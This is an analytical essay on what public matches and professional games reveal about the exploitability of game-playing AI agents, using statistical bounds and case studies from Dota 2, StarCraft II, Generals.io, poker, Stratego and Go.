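When developers let the public play against an agent, it faces hundreds or thousands of opponents, some of whom deliberately look for weaknesses. But unlike a trained adversary, these people can't inspect the agent's probabilities or play millions of practice games against it, so they are unlikely to find a best response. If the same people beat an agent repeatedly, they show that it is exploitable, but their failure to beat it is harder to interpret.

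### What 300 wins in a row show

Suppose an agent plays 300 games and wins them all. If it loses each game independently with probability $q$, the chance of seeing no loss is $(1-q)^{300}$, which falls below 5% once $q$ exceeds

$$1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

With 95% confidence, the loss rate is therefore below about 1%. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 26% after 10 games without a loss, 9.5% after 30 and 0.1% after 3,000. For long runs, 3 divided by the number of games closely approximates this limit.

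The limit applies to the average loss rate against opponents drawn in the same way as the first 300. An average of 1% could mean that every opponent wins one game in a hundred, or that one opponent in a hundred wins every time. If one player in 1,000 has a method that always works, there is a 74% chance that 300 randomly drawn opponents include no such player. The calculation does not cover opponents that never appear in public play, such as a program trained to beat the agent.

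The games also have to be independent. If ten people play 30 games each, and each person either has a winning method or doesn't, the 300 games amount to only ten observations. Up to 26% of players could then have such a method. If 300 people play one game each, the games are closer to independent, but no one gets a second game in which to use what they learned from the first.

### OpenAI's one-on-one bot

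In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, helped by computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. OpenAI began with the one-on-one version, which some tournaments use, and trained a bot mainly by self-play. *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's games against current and former professionals during the week of that year's world championship.

| Date in August 2017 | Opponent | Bot's record |
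|---|---|---|
| 7 | Blitz | 3–0 |
| 7 | Pajkatt | 2–1 |
| 7 | CC&C | 3–0 |
| 9 | Arteezy | 10–0 |
| 10 | Sumail | 6–0 |
| 11 | Dendi | 2–0 |

When OpenAI announced the result on August 11, it described the bot as undefeated that week against many top professionals. Pajkatt had won a single game by buying a magic wand early, which was unusual. He baited the bot into a fight and then used the wand and other items to heal. The bot was usually good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI had limited the bots in training to a few dozen sets of items, and it then added Pajkatt's set to the list.

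OpenAI kept changing the bot during the week, so the 26 wins in the table come from several strategies. Sumail called the newest version unbeatable after losing to it 6–0. He also played the version from August 9, the day Arteezy lost ten games, and "goes 2–1", which seems to mean that he won two games out of three. These results would be consistent even if Arteezy had faced exactly the same version, because ten wins in a row show only that a bot beats that particular player at least 74% of the time, not how often it beats another.

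OpenAI then set up the bot at an event at the championship, where visitors played over 1,000 games and tried to beat it by any means possible. They found three kinds of exploit:

- A player could attract the creeps as soon as they appeared and lead them around the map. Dozens of creeps would end up chasing the player, and the bot's tower eventually fell by attrition.
- Two cheap items made a player much faster than the bot at the start, which allowed a quick first kill. The player then had to use this head start to kill the bot once more.
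- A player could kill the bot at the start by hitting it with three to five spells in quick succession. This took a lot of skill, but several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it.

All but one of the professionals in the table had higher ratings than that. The first method doesn't require winning a fight. It probably worked because the bot had learned from games against other bots, none of which led creeps around the map. OpenAI does not say how many of the 1,000 games the visitors won, so the bot's loss rate at the event is unknown. But people with no access to the bot's network found several weaknesses that had not appeared in its matches against professionals. OpenAI thought it could fix them the same way as the wand, but each such fix covers only an opponent that someone has already found.

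Training only against bots could also teach habits suited to those bots. Two days after Pajkatt's win, OpenAI's newest version lost a lot of health at the start of its test games but played very well afterwards. The developers found that it was baiting the other bots into attacking. They used Monday's version for the opening until more self-play taught the bot to counter the trick.

### OpenAI Five's open weekend

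OpenAI Five played five-against-five Dota 2 with some simplified rules and a limited choice of characters. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public from April 18 to 21. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had known clever strategies could exploit its one-on-one bot, but did not know how far this was also true of OpenAI Five. It invited players to help find out.

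OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. According to Packt Hub, the wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Without those, the record is 4,075 to 42, or 99.0%.

GamesBeat reports that humans took 459 games to get their first win against OpenAI Five. A run of that length without a loss puts the agent's loss rate below about 0.65% with 95% confidence, and its loss rate for the whole weekend was 0.58%. The early games therefore gave an accurate upper limit on the average loss rate, but they didn't show how badly OpenAI Five would do against one particular team, which went on to win ten games in a row.

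The losses were concentrated in a few teams that were clearly far better than others at beating OpenAI Five. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team accounted for ten of the losses and that three other teams won three games in a row. These four teams inflicted at least 19 of the 42 losses. If OpenAI Five had had an independent 0.58% chance of losing each game, the chance of any three-game losing streak that weekend would have been about 0.14%, and the chance of a ten-game streak would have been about 3 in 10^19.

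According to ONE Esports, the team with ten straight wins split-pushed in every game, meaning that its players spread out and attacked towers in different parts of the map instead of meeting the other side in one large fight. If the team had planned to play only those ten games, the wins would show with 95% confidence that it could beat OpenAI Five at least 74% of the time, and so that exploitability was at least 0.24. The true lower bound is smaller because the team attracted attention only through its streak, and the press reports don't include how many other games it played. They also leave out what the three other teams did.

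Excluding these ten games would raise OpenAI Five's win rate only from 99.42% to 99.56%. A four-day event leaves little time for a method of beating the agent to spread, so the win rate mostly measures how the agent does against people who don't know its weaknesses.

GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. This figure is partly a selection effect, because a team that played once and won has a perfect record. If the figure pools all their games, these teams played about 175 games in total, and the other teams lost all of their roughly 7,080 games.

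### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races, and most of the map is hidden. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each, though TLO was not playing the race he plays professionally.

These matches gave the professionals little opportunity to exploit a weakness. DeepMind had trained a "league" of many agents against one another and, according to *AlphaStar* (2019), drew agents from it without replacement, so each professional met a new agent in every game. If MaNa found a flaw in one agent, he had no second game against that agent to exploit it.

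MaNa beat an eleventh agent in a live game on January 24, 2019. The earlier agents could observe everything visible to them on the map at once, but this one had to move a camera as people do. DeepMind had trained it for only seven days.

DeepMind's post doesn't explain how MaNa won, but people who watched the game described several mistakes by AlphaStar. MaNa repeatedly threatened its base with a flying transport. A commenter under the gaming site Team Liquid's report, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), thought AlphaStar's mistake was responding the same way every time. MaNa could therefore learn the response and exploit it within a single game. The report itself attributes his win to careful scouting and a powerful army of Immortals, heavily armoured units that beat AlphaStar's large force of lighter Stalkers. According to another commenter, MaNa himself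 said the raids did not win him the game.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, writes that MaNa exploited AlphaStar's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly. He offers three possible explanations for AlphaStar's loss: the agent had trouble controlling the camera, it had not trained for long enough, or all the agents had easily exploitable flaws and MaNa needed six games to learn how to use them. He thinks the first two were mainly responsible, partly because this agent seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map.

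One win is weak statistical evidence. A player who beats an agent in only one game out of 20 has a 5% chance of winning the first. The agent's mistakes are better evidence of a weakness than the result, but without a rematch against the same agent, nobody could measure how reliably MaNa could have exploited them.

### Anonymous games on the StarCraft II ladder

DeepMind later tested new versions of AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which matches players by rating. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report final ratings of 6,275 for the Protoss agent, 6,048 for the Terran agent and 5,835 for the Zerg agent. All three agents were rated at Grandmaster level, the highest league, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. These agents used the in-game camera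 and had tighter speed limits than the December agents.

AlphaStar played only people who had opted in, and it used anonymous accounts so that they didn't know which games were against a program. DeepMind stopped an early test after 50 of the 60 planned games per race because AlphaStar's anonymity had been compromised. For the final test, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts, partly to make AlphaStar harder to identify. Vinyals and colleagues say they chose these conditions to measure strength while opponents' behaviour stayed roughly constant. They acknowledge that the conditions do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

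Anonymity makes sense when measuring a rating, since players who recognise a program may change how they play. But it also removes the opponents who matter most for testing exploitability. Someone who doesn't know she is playing AlphaStar has no reason to try a tactic that would fail against a person but might confuse a program. If she wins with a strange tactic, she won't know that it is worth repeating or which account to look for.

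AlphaStar's final test was also small, with 30 games per race. If one opponent in 20 had a method that always worked, an agent would have about a 21% chance of meeting none of them in 30 games. If only one in 50 had such a method, the chance would be 55%. The Protoss agent won all its games against Terran players, but if those made up a third of its 30 games, its true loss rate against them could still have been as high as 26%. AlphaStar's results closely matched the predictions of Battle.net's rating formula, as human players' results do, which is reassuring about its average performance at each level of opponent.

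### Exploiters inside AlphaStar's training

DeepMind had tried to deal with the worst case during training. Vinyals and colleagues warn that in a game with many cycles, pursuing the highest average win rate may produce strategies that are easy to exploit. They therefore trained three kinds of agent together for 44 days:

- Three main agents, one per race, were the ones that DeepMind later tested on the ladder.
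- Three main exploiters trained to beat the main agents. When one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, DeepMind added a frozen copy to the league and reset the exploiter to a network that imitated human players.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat every agent in the league.

The exploiters did not have to be strong in general. About three million three-agent cycles in the league's results included at least one exploiter, compared with about 200 that included only main agents.

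An average-based training method could largely ignore an exploiter, because it is only one opponent among hundreds. AlphaStar's main agents instead played about half of their training games against opponents chosen with weights of

$$(1-x)^p$$

where $x$ is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and $p$ controls how strongly training concentrates on difficult opponents. Suppose that the league contains 900 agents, that a main agent beats 899 of them 90% of the time, and that it always loses to the last one. With equal weights, it would meet this exploiter in 0.1% of games. With $p=2$, each ordinary opponent has a weight of 0.01 and the exploiter a weight of 1, so its share is 1/(899 × 0.01 + 1), or about 10%. The agent then has a strong incentive to fix the weakness.

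In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues compared self-play alone with a combination of self-play and this approach. The Elo ratings were almost the same, 1519 for self-play alone and 1540 for the combination. But an agent's lowest win rate against any of its own earlier versions, averaged over training, was 46% with self-play alone and about 70% with the combination. A developer who looked only at Elo would have missed most of this difference. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1824, so preparing for difficult opponents also improved their average results.

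Training against exploiters could correct specific mistakes in AlphaStar's play. TLO, who joined the project, showed Rock Paper Shotgun a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a defensive wall of buildings. Vinyals attributed this to reinforcement learning and especially to the exploiters, which would attack if the wall was not perfect.

During training, the main exploiters became less successful, and the main agents did better against 17 strategies they had not trained against. Vinyals and colleagues take both results as signs of growing robustness. The second is stronger evidence, because the exploiters may have become less successful only because they won too few games to learn from, as seems to have happened to the chess exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained. Neither result puts an upper bound on how often a new exploiter could beat the finished agents.

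### The Generals.io agent

A more recent test, on Generals.io, avoids some of these problems because the developers left one unchanged agent on a public ladder for two months. Generals.io is a simpler war game played on a grid. Each player sees only the area around their own territory, moves once every half second and tries to capture the opponent's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained the agent for seven days on four graphics processors, using only games against its current self (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

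From April 8 to June 8, 2026, the agent played 1,147 rated games against 173 accounts and won 946 (82.5%). It came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period. Straka and colleagues also recalculated everyone's ratings from 173,776 ranked games, and the agent came first under every setting they tried. The table gives its results by opponent rating and its records against the two strongest humans and an older rule-based bot. The records against the two humans include 15 games played after June 8, up to September 20.

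| Opponents | Agent's record | Win rate | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans rated below 80 | 306–40 | 88.4% | 85% |
| Humans rated 80–89 | 198–37 | 84.3% | 79% |
| Humans rated 90–99 | 263–67 | 79.7% | 75% |
| Humans rated 100 or more | 110–48 | 69.6% | 63% |
| Mithraaaa | 189–67 | 73.8% | 68% |
| shimatetsu | 32–18 | 64.0% | 51% |
| Human.exe, a bot | 13–0 | 100% | 79% |

By the same calculation as in the 300-game example, the 13 games without a loss in the last row are consistent with a loss rate as high as about 21%.

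Mithraaaa's 256 games are the best evidence from public play that an agent can withstand one strong player's repeated attempts to beat it. The agent's strategy stayed fixed, so anything he learned about it remained useful, yet he won only about a quarter of the games. But he was playing ordinary ladder games, and may not have wanted to try strange tactics that might fail many times before they worked.

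Most other players had far less opportunity to learn. The 24 opponents who played at least ten games in the two months played about 800 of the 1,147 games. The nearly 150 remaining accounts averaged between two and three games each. None of the 24 had a winning record against the agent, but one won 9 games out of 21, so that player's true win rate could be above 50%.

Straka and colleagues also fitted a curve to the results against humans. It predicts that the agent would break even against a player rated 132, well above the 109 of the highest-rated human it played. But the curve assumes that a player's chance of winning depends only on their rating, so it would not fit a player with an ordinary rating who specialized in beating the agent.

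Straka and colleagues published all the replays, but they don't say whether the agent's losses followed a common pattern. They also don't report training an opponent to beat the agent or estimating its exploitability. They base the term "superhuman" on the agent's first places, ratings and results against the strongest humans, all of which measure performance only against the opponents who were on the ladder.

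The new agent's training gives some reason to want such a test. According to Straka and colleagues, the developers of an earlier Generals.io agent found that self-play with rewards only for winning and losing led to an overly aggressive, exploitable strategy. Straka and colleagues trained their agent with the same kind of reward, though for much longer. Their released simulator can run about 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor, so anyone with a copy of the trained agent could give an adversary far more practice against it than all the players on the ladder had in two months.

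## Matches against professionals and claims of equilibrium play

A match against professionals measures only a program's average result against the people who played it. Many of the programs that have beaten top professionals were built with methods designed to find an equilibrium, but their wins do not prove that those methods succeeded.

### Libratus

In January 2017, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in that game. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it won by 147 mbb/h overall and beat each of the four. If the hands are independent, the reported significance implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/h, so the overall win is very unlikely to be due to luck.

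Libratus first computed a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified version of the game. From the third of the four betting rounds onwards, it solved a more detailed version of the rest of the hand during play, including the exact bet its opponent had just made. Brown and Sandholm prove a limit on the exploitability of this method:

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma)\le\text{exploitability}(\sigma^*)+2\Delta$$

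Here $\sigma$ is the resulting strategy, and $\sigma^*$ is the least exploitable strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the parts of the game that Libratus solves again. $\Delta$ is the largest error in Libratus's estimates of what an opponent could win with each hand against $\sigma^*$. The theorem does not guarantee that either term is small. If the blueprint is poor in the early rounds, $\sigma^*$ may be highly exploitable too, and finding $\Delta$ would require computing an exact best response, which is infeasible in a game this large.

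Brown and Sandholm did calculate exploitability exactly in three smaller versions of hold'em, where the program searched once, when it reached the last betting round. In the table, "unsafe" search assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint, while "safe" search also protects against opponents who have not. The figures are in mbb/h.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
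|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe search | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe search | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe search did best in one game but made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable in another. Safe search cut exploitability by a factor of more than four in all three games. In another small game, the program faced a bet size that its simplified version of the game left out. Solving for that bet directly, instead of treating it as a similar one, reduced exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb/h.

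These figures support the method, but they don't apply to the program that played the professionals. For the full game, the paper's evidence consists of the match against the professionals and a win by 63 ± 28 mbb/h over Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner. As with the competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, these results give no useful bound on Libratus's exploitability.

The professionals also didn't face the same strategy throughout the match. In the first two betting rounds, Libratus mostly followed its blueprint and rounded unfamiliar bets to similar sizes, so a player could look for sizes that it rounded badly. At the end of each day, Libratus checked which first-round bet sizes its opponents had used most and how far these were from the sizes already in the blueprint. It chose several, computed responses to them overnight and added those that were ready by morning.

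Brown and Sandholm point out that these repairs work against every opponent, not only the four professionals. But the repairs covered only bet sizes that those four had used often, and a best response could use a size that none of them tried. Because of the repairs, a professional who found a profitable bet one day might find the weakness gone the next. The result of 147 mbb/h is an average over a series of improving strategies, so it is weaker evidence of how well any one of them would withstand weeks of probing.

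### Pluribus

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2019, plays six-player no-limit hold'em. In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. After a statistical correction for luck, it won 48 mbb/h, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Pluribus won 32 mbb/h overall, with a standard error of 15, although its lead over Ferguson was not statistically significant on its own.

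Brown and Sandholm did not claim that Pluribus plays an equilibrium. No theorem guarantees that its training converges to one with more than two players, and even an equilibrium strategy would not protect a player from losing at a six-player table. Their paper gives no exploitability figure, and it isn't obvious what such a figure should measure. It could measure how much a single opponent could gain by changing strategy while the other four play as before, or how much all five could win from Pluribus by working together, which might be far more.

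The Pluribus experiment was not designed to test whether players could exploit the program, either together or alone. The professionals played under aliases, did not know who else was taking part, and were paid according to their individual results, so they had little opportunity or reason to work together against the program. A single player had a better chance of finding a weakness, because Pluribus never changed its strategy and everyone could follow how each alias played. But the 13 professionals averaged only about 3,800 hands each.

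Brown and Sandholm suggest that Pluribus offers an outside view of what optimal play should look like. During self-play, it largely gave up "limping" (entering a hand by only calling the big blind), which most professionals also consider a mistake. But it often made "donk bets" (betting first in a round after ending the previous one with a call), which conventional wisdom advises against. Its winnings suggest that it can beat strong players despite such habits, but not that the habits are optimal against someone who has prepared for them.

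### DeepNash and Ataraxos

Stratego is a two-player board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. It has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in hold'em, so calculating exploitability exactly is infeasible.

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash (2022), used a training method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the Gravon website in April 2022. Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, consider this a weak test. Most serious players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. Like AlphaStar's opponents in its anonymous games, they had no reason to look for exploits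 that work only against programs.

At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. This record neither supports nor rules out equilibrium play, and it doesn't measure exploitability. Further tests may be impossible. When Sokota and colleagues asked for a match against DeepNash, DeepMind replied that the program's code no longer works.

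Their own program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. This match came closer than most to testing the worst case, because Sokota and colleagues told Niemeijer that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, spread the 20 games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him extra for each win or draw. If he had found a reliable exploit, he could have repeated it, but he won only once. If the games were independent, one win in 20 would put his chance of winning a game below about 22% with 95% confidence, but Sokota and colleagues caution that the games were far from independent because he was adapting. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

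Niemeijer had more time to learn in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per player. He first played 50 games against a version of Ataraxos that did not search ahead, and lost narrowly, with 21 wins, 26 losses and 3 draws. He then played 50 against a version with search, which arranged its pieces the same way and had a similar style. Despite this experience, he did worse, with 14 wins, 31 losses and 5 draws.

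These are good results against a determined opponent, but even 100 games give little chance to find weaknesses. Ataraxos played 163 million games of ordinary Stratego in training, and an adversary trained against it could play a similar number. Sokota and colleagues report neither such an adversary nor an exploitability estimate for the full game. They call the program superhuman but do not base this on a claim that it plays an equilibrium.

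Their training method penalises strategies that become too predictable, and gradually reduces the penalty. When they reduced it too quickly during development, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. In the final run, later versions generally beat earlier ones over 2,000 games per pairing. This suggests steady improvement, but versions from one training run may all share a weakness that none of them has learned to exploit.

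### From match results to equilibrium claims

The table compares what each program's matches measured with what its developers claimed.

| Program | Results against people | Claim about equilibrium | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Won 147 mbb/h over 120,000 hands | Method approximates an equilibrium, with a conditional limit on its exploitability | Unknown; exact figures only for smaller games |
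| Pluribus | Won 48 mbb/h over 10,000 hands | None; the goal was to beat people | Unknown, and open to several definitions |
| DeepNash | Won 42 of 50 online games, then 19 of 28 at a championship | Training method aims at an equilibrium | Unknown |
| Ataraxos | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against a world champion | None; "superhuman" rests on match results | Unknown |

Other researchers sometimes describe these programs as if someone had measured the values in the last column. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, write that DeepStack, Libratus, Pluribus and another poker program succeeded by learning "low-exploitability, approximately-NE strategies" (NE is Nash equilibrium). Libratus's developers aimed for such a strategy, but the description is not a measured result, and it claims more than Pluribus's developers aimed for.

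Brown and Sandholm are more cautious in a note to the Pluribus paper. They observe that people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs with experience, and suggest that this may be because the programs' training methods were not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium. This is plausible, but a method with that guarantee can still produce an exploitable program. It did so for most of the 2010 limit hold'em programs, whose developers had solved simplified games. The evidence that Cepheus plays close to an equilibrium is much stronger because its developers calculated its exploitability in the full game.

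### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the Go program KataGo two games to one. He had a two-stone handicap, meaning two of his stones were on the board before KataGo's first move. The Korea Times (2026) reports that he had studied KataGo for months and that some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones.

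The handicap was worth about 18 points and gave Shin an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start. He lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. KataGo made up more than 18 points in the first game, about 14 in the second and about 7 in the third. These figures show only roughly how much stronger it was than Shin, because a player who is ahead may give up points to make the win safer.

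Three games also leave a lot of uncertainty. A player with a 20% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 10% of the time. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

The result is not evidence that KataGo is exploitable, because Shin did not score more than the value of the game. With an 18-point head start, his side almost certainly wins under perfect play, so the value to him is about 1. He won two games out of three, a score of 0.67, and even three wins would only have matched the value.

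Wang and colleagues trained weak Go programs that reliably beat KataGo in even games, so the best human's need for a handicap does not show that nobody can beat KataGo without one.

Shin won with conventional play. In the second game, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, he followed a standard opening sequence of more than 50 moves without error, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. He mostly avoided fights, but later cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two when he had time to calculate the consequences. The match therefore gives a rough idea of how large a head start the best human needs in ordinary play.

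### Winning more by leaving equilibrium

A player who knows an opponent's habits can often win more than an equilibrium strategy would. In the earlier poker example, the pot holds 2 units, the program is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and it bets 1 unit with every strong hand. If it also bluffs with a third of its weak hands, it wins 1.33 units on average whether the opponent calls or folds.

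Now suppose the opponent calls only half the time. The program can raise its average to 1.5 by bluffing with every weak hand. But this also makes it more exploitable, because it wins an average of $2-c$ against an opponent who calls with probability $c$, and so only 1 against someone who always calls.

Brown and Sandholm describe a similar trade-off in Libratus. Its original blueprint lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 8 ± 15 mbb/h. After adjustments to the last two betting rounds, such as removing actions that the blueprint rarely chose, it won by 18 ± 21 mbb/h. They write that removing rare actions helps against programs that do not adjust, but increases exploitability by making the strategy more predictable. The full version of Libratus did not use these adjustments in the last two rounds.

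AlphaExploitem is a poker agent designed to win more from flawed opponents. Its input includes the record of earlier hands against the same opponent, so it can respond to that opponent's habits. It trained against strong agents, its own earlier versions and simple players with built-in flaws, such as one that almost always raises. Murgoci and colleagues tested it in Kuhn and Leduc poker against the flawed players from its training and against new ones. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand.

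| Game and opponents | Equilibrium strategy | AlphaExploitem without the record | AlphaExploitem with the record | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, familiar players | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new players | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, familiar players | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new players | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The last column averages the best-response results for the individual opponents. The paper gives some of these figures in chips and others in big blinds, but compares them directly. When given the record of earlier hands, AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much as the equilibrium strategy in every row. Against new players, it won about 60% of the maximum possible amount in Leduc and half in Kuhn.

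In Leduc, AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy, but this doesn't test its worst case, because an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit its opponent. A more dangerous opponent might fold too often for several hands to encourage AlphaExploitem to bluff more, and then start calling. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the agent against opponents who adapt, and they do not report its exploitability.

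Such a figure would be harder to calculate than usual, even in games this small. Researchers can find a best response to an ordinary Kuhn or Leduc strategy one hand at a time. AlphaExploitem's choices also depend on earlier hands, and it trained on 100-hand sessions, so researchers would have to calculate a best response over a whole session.
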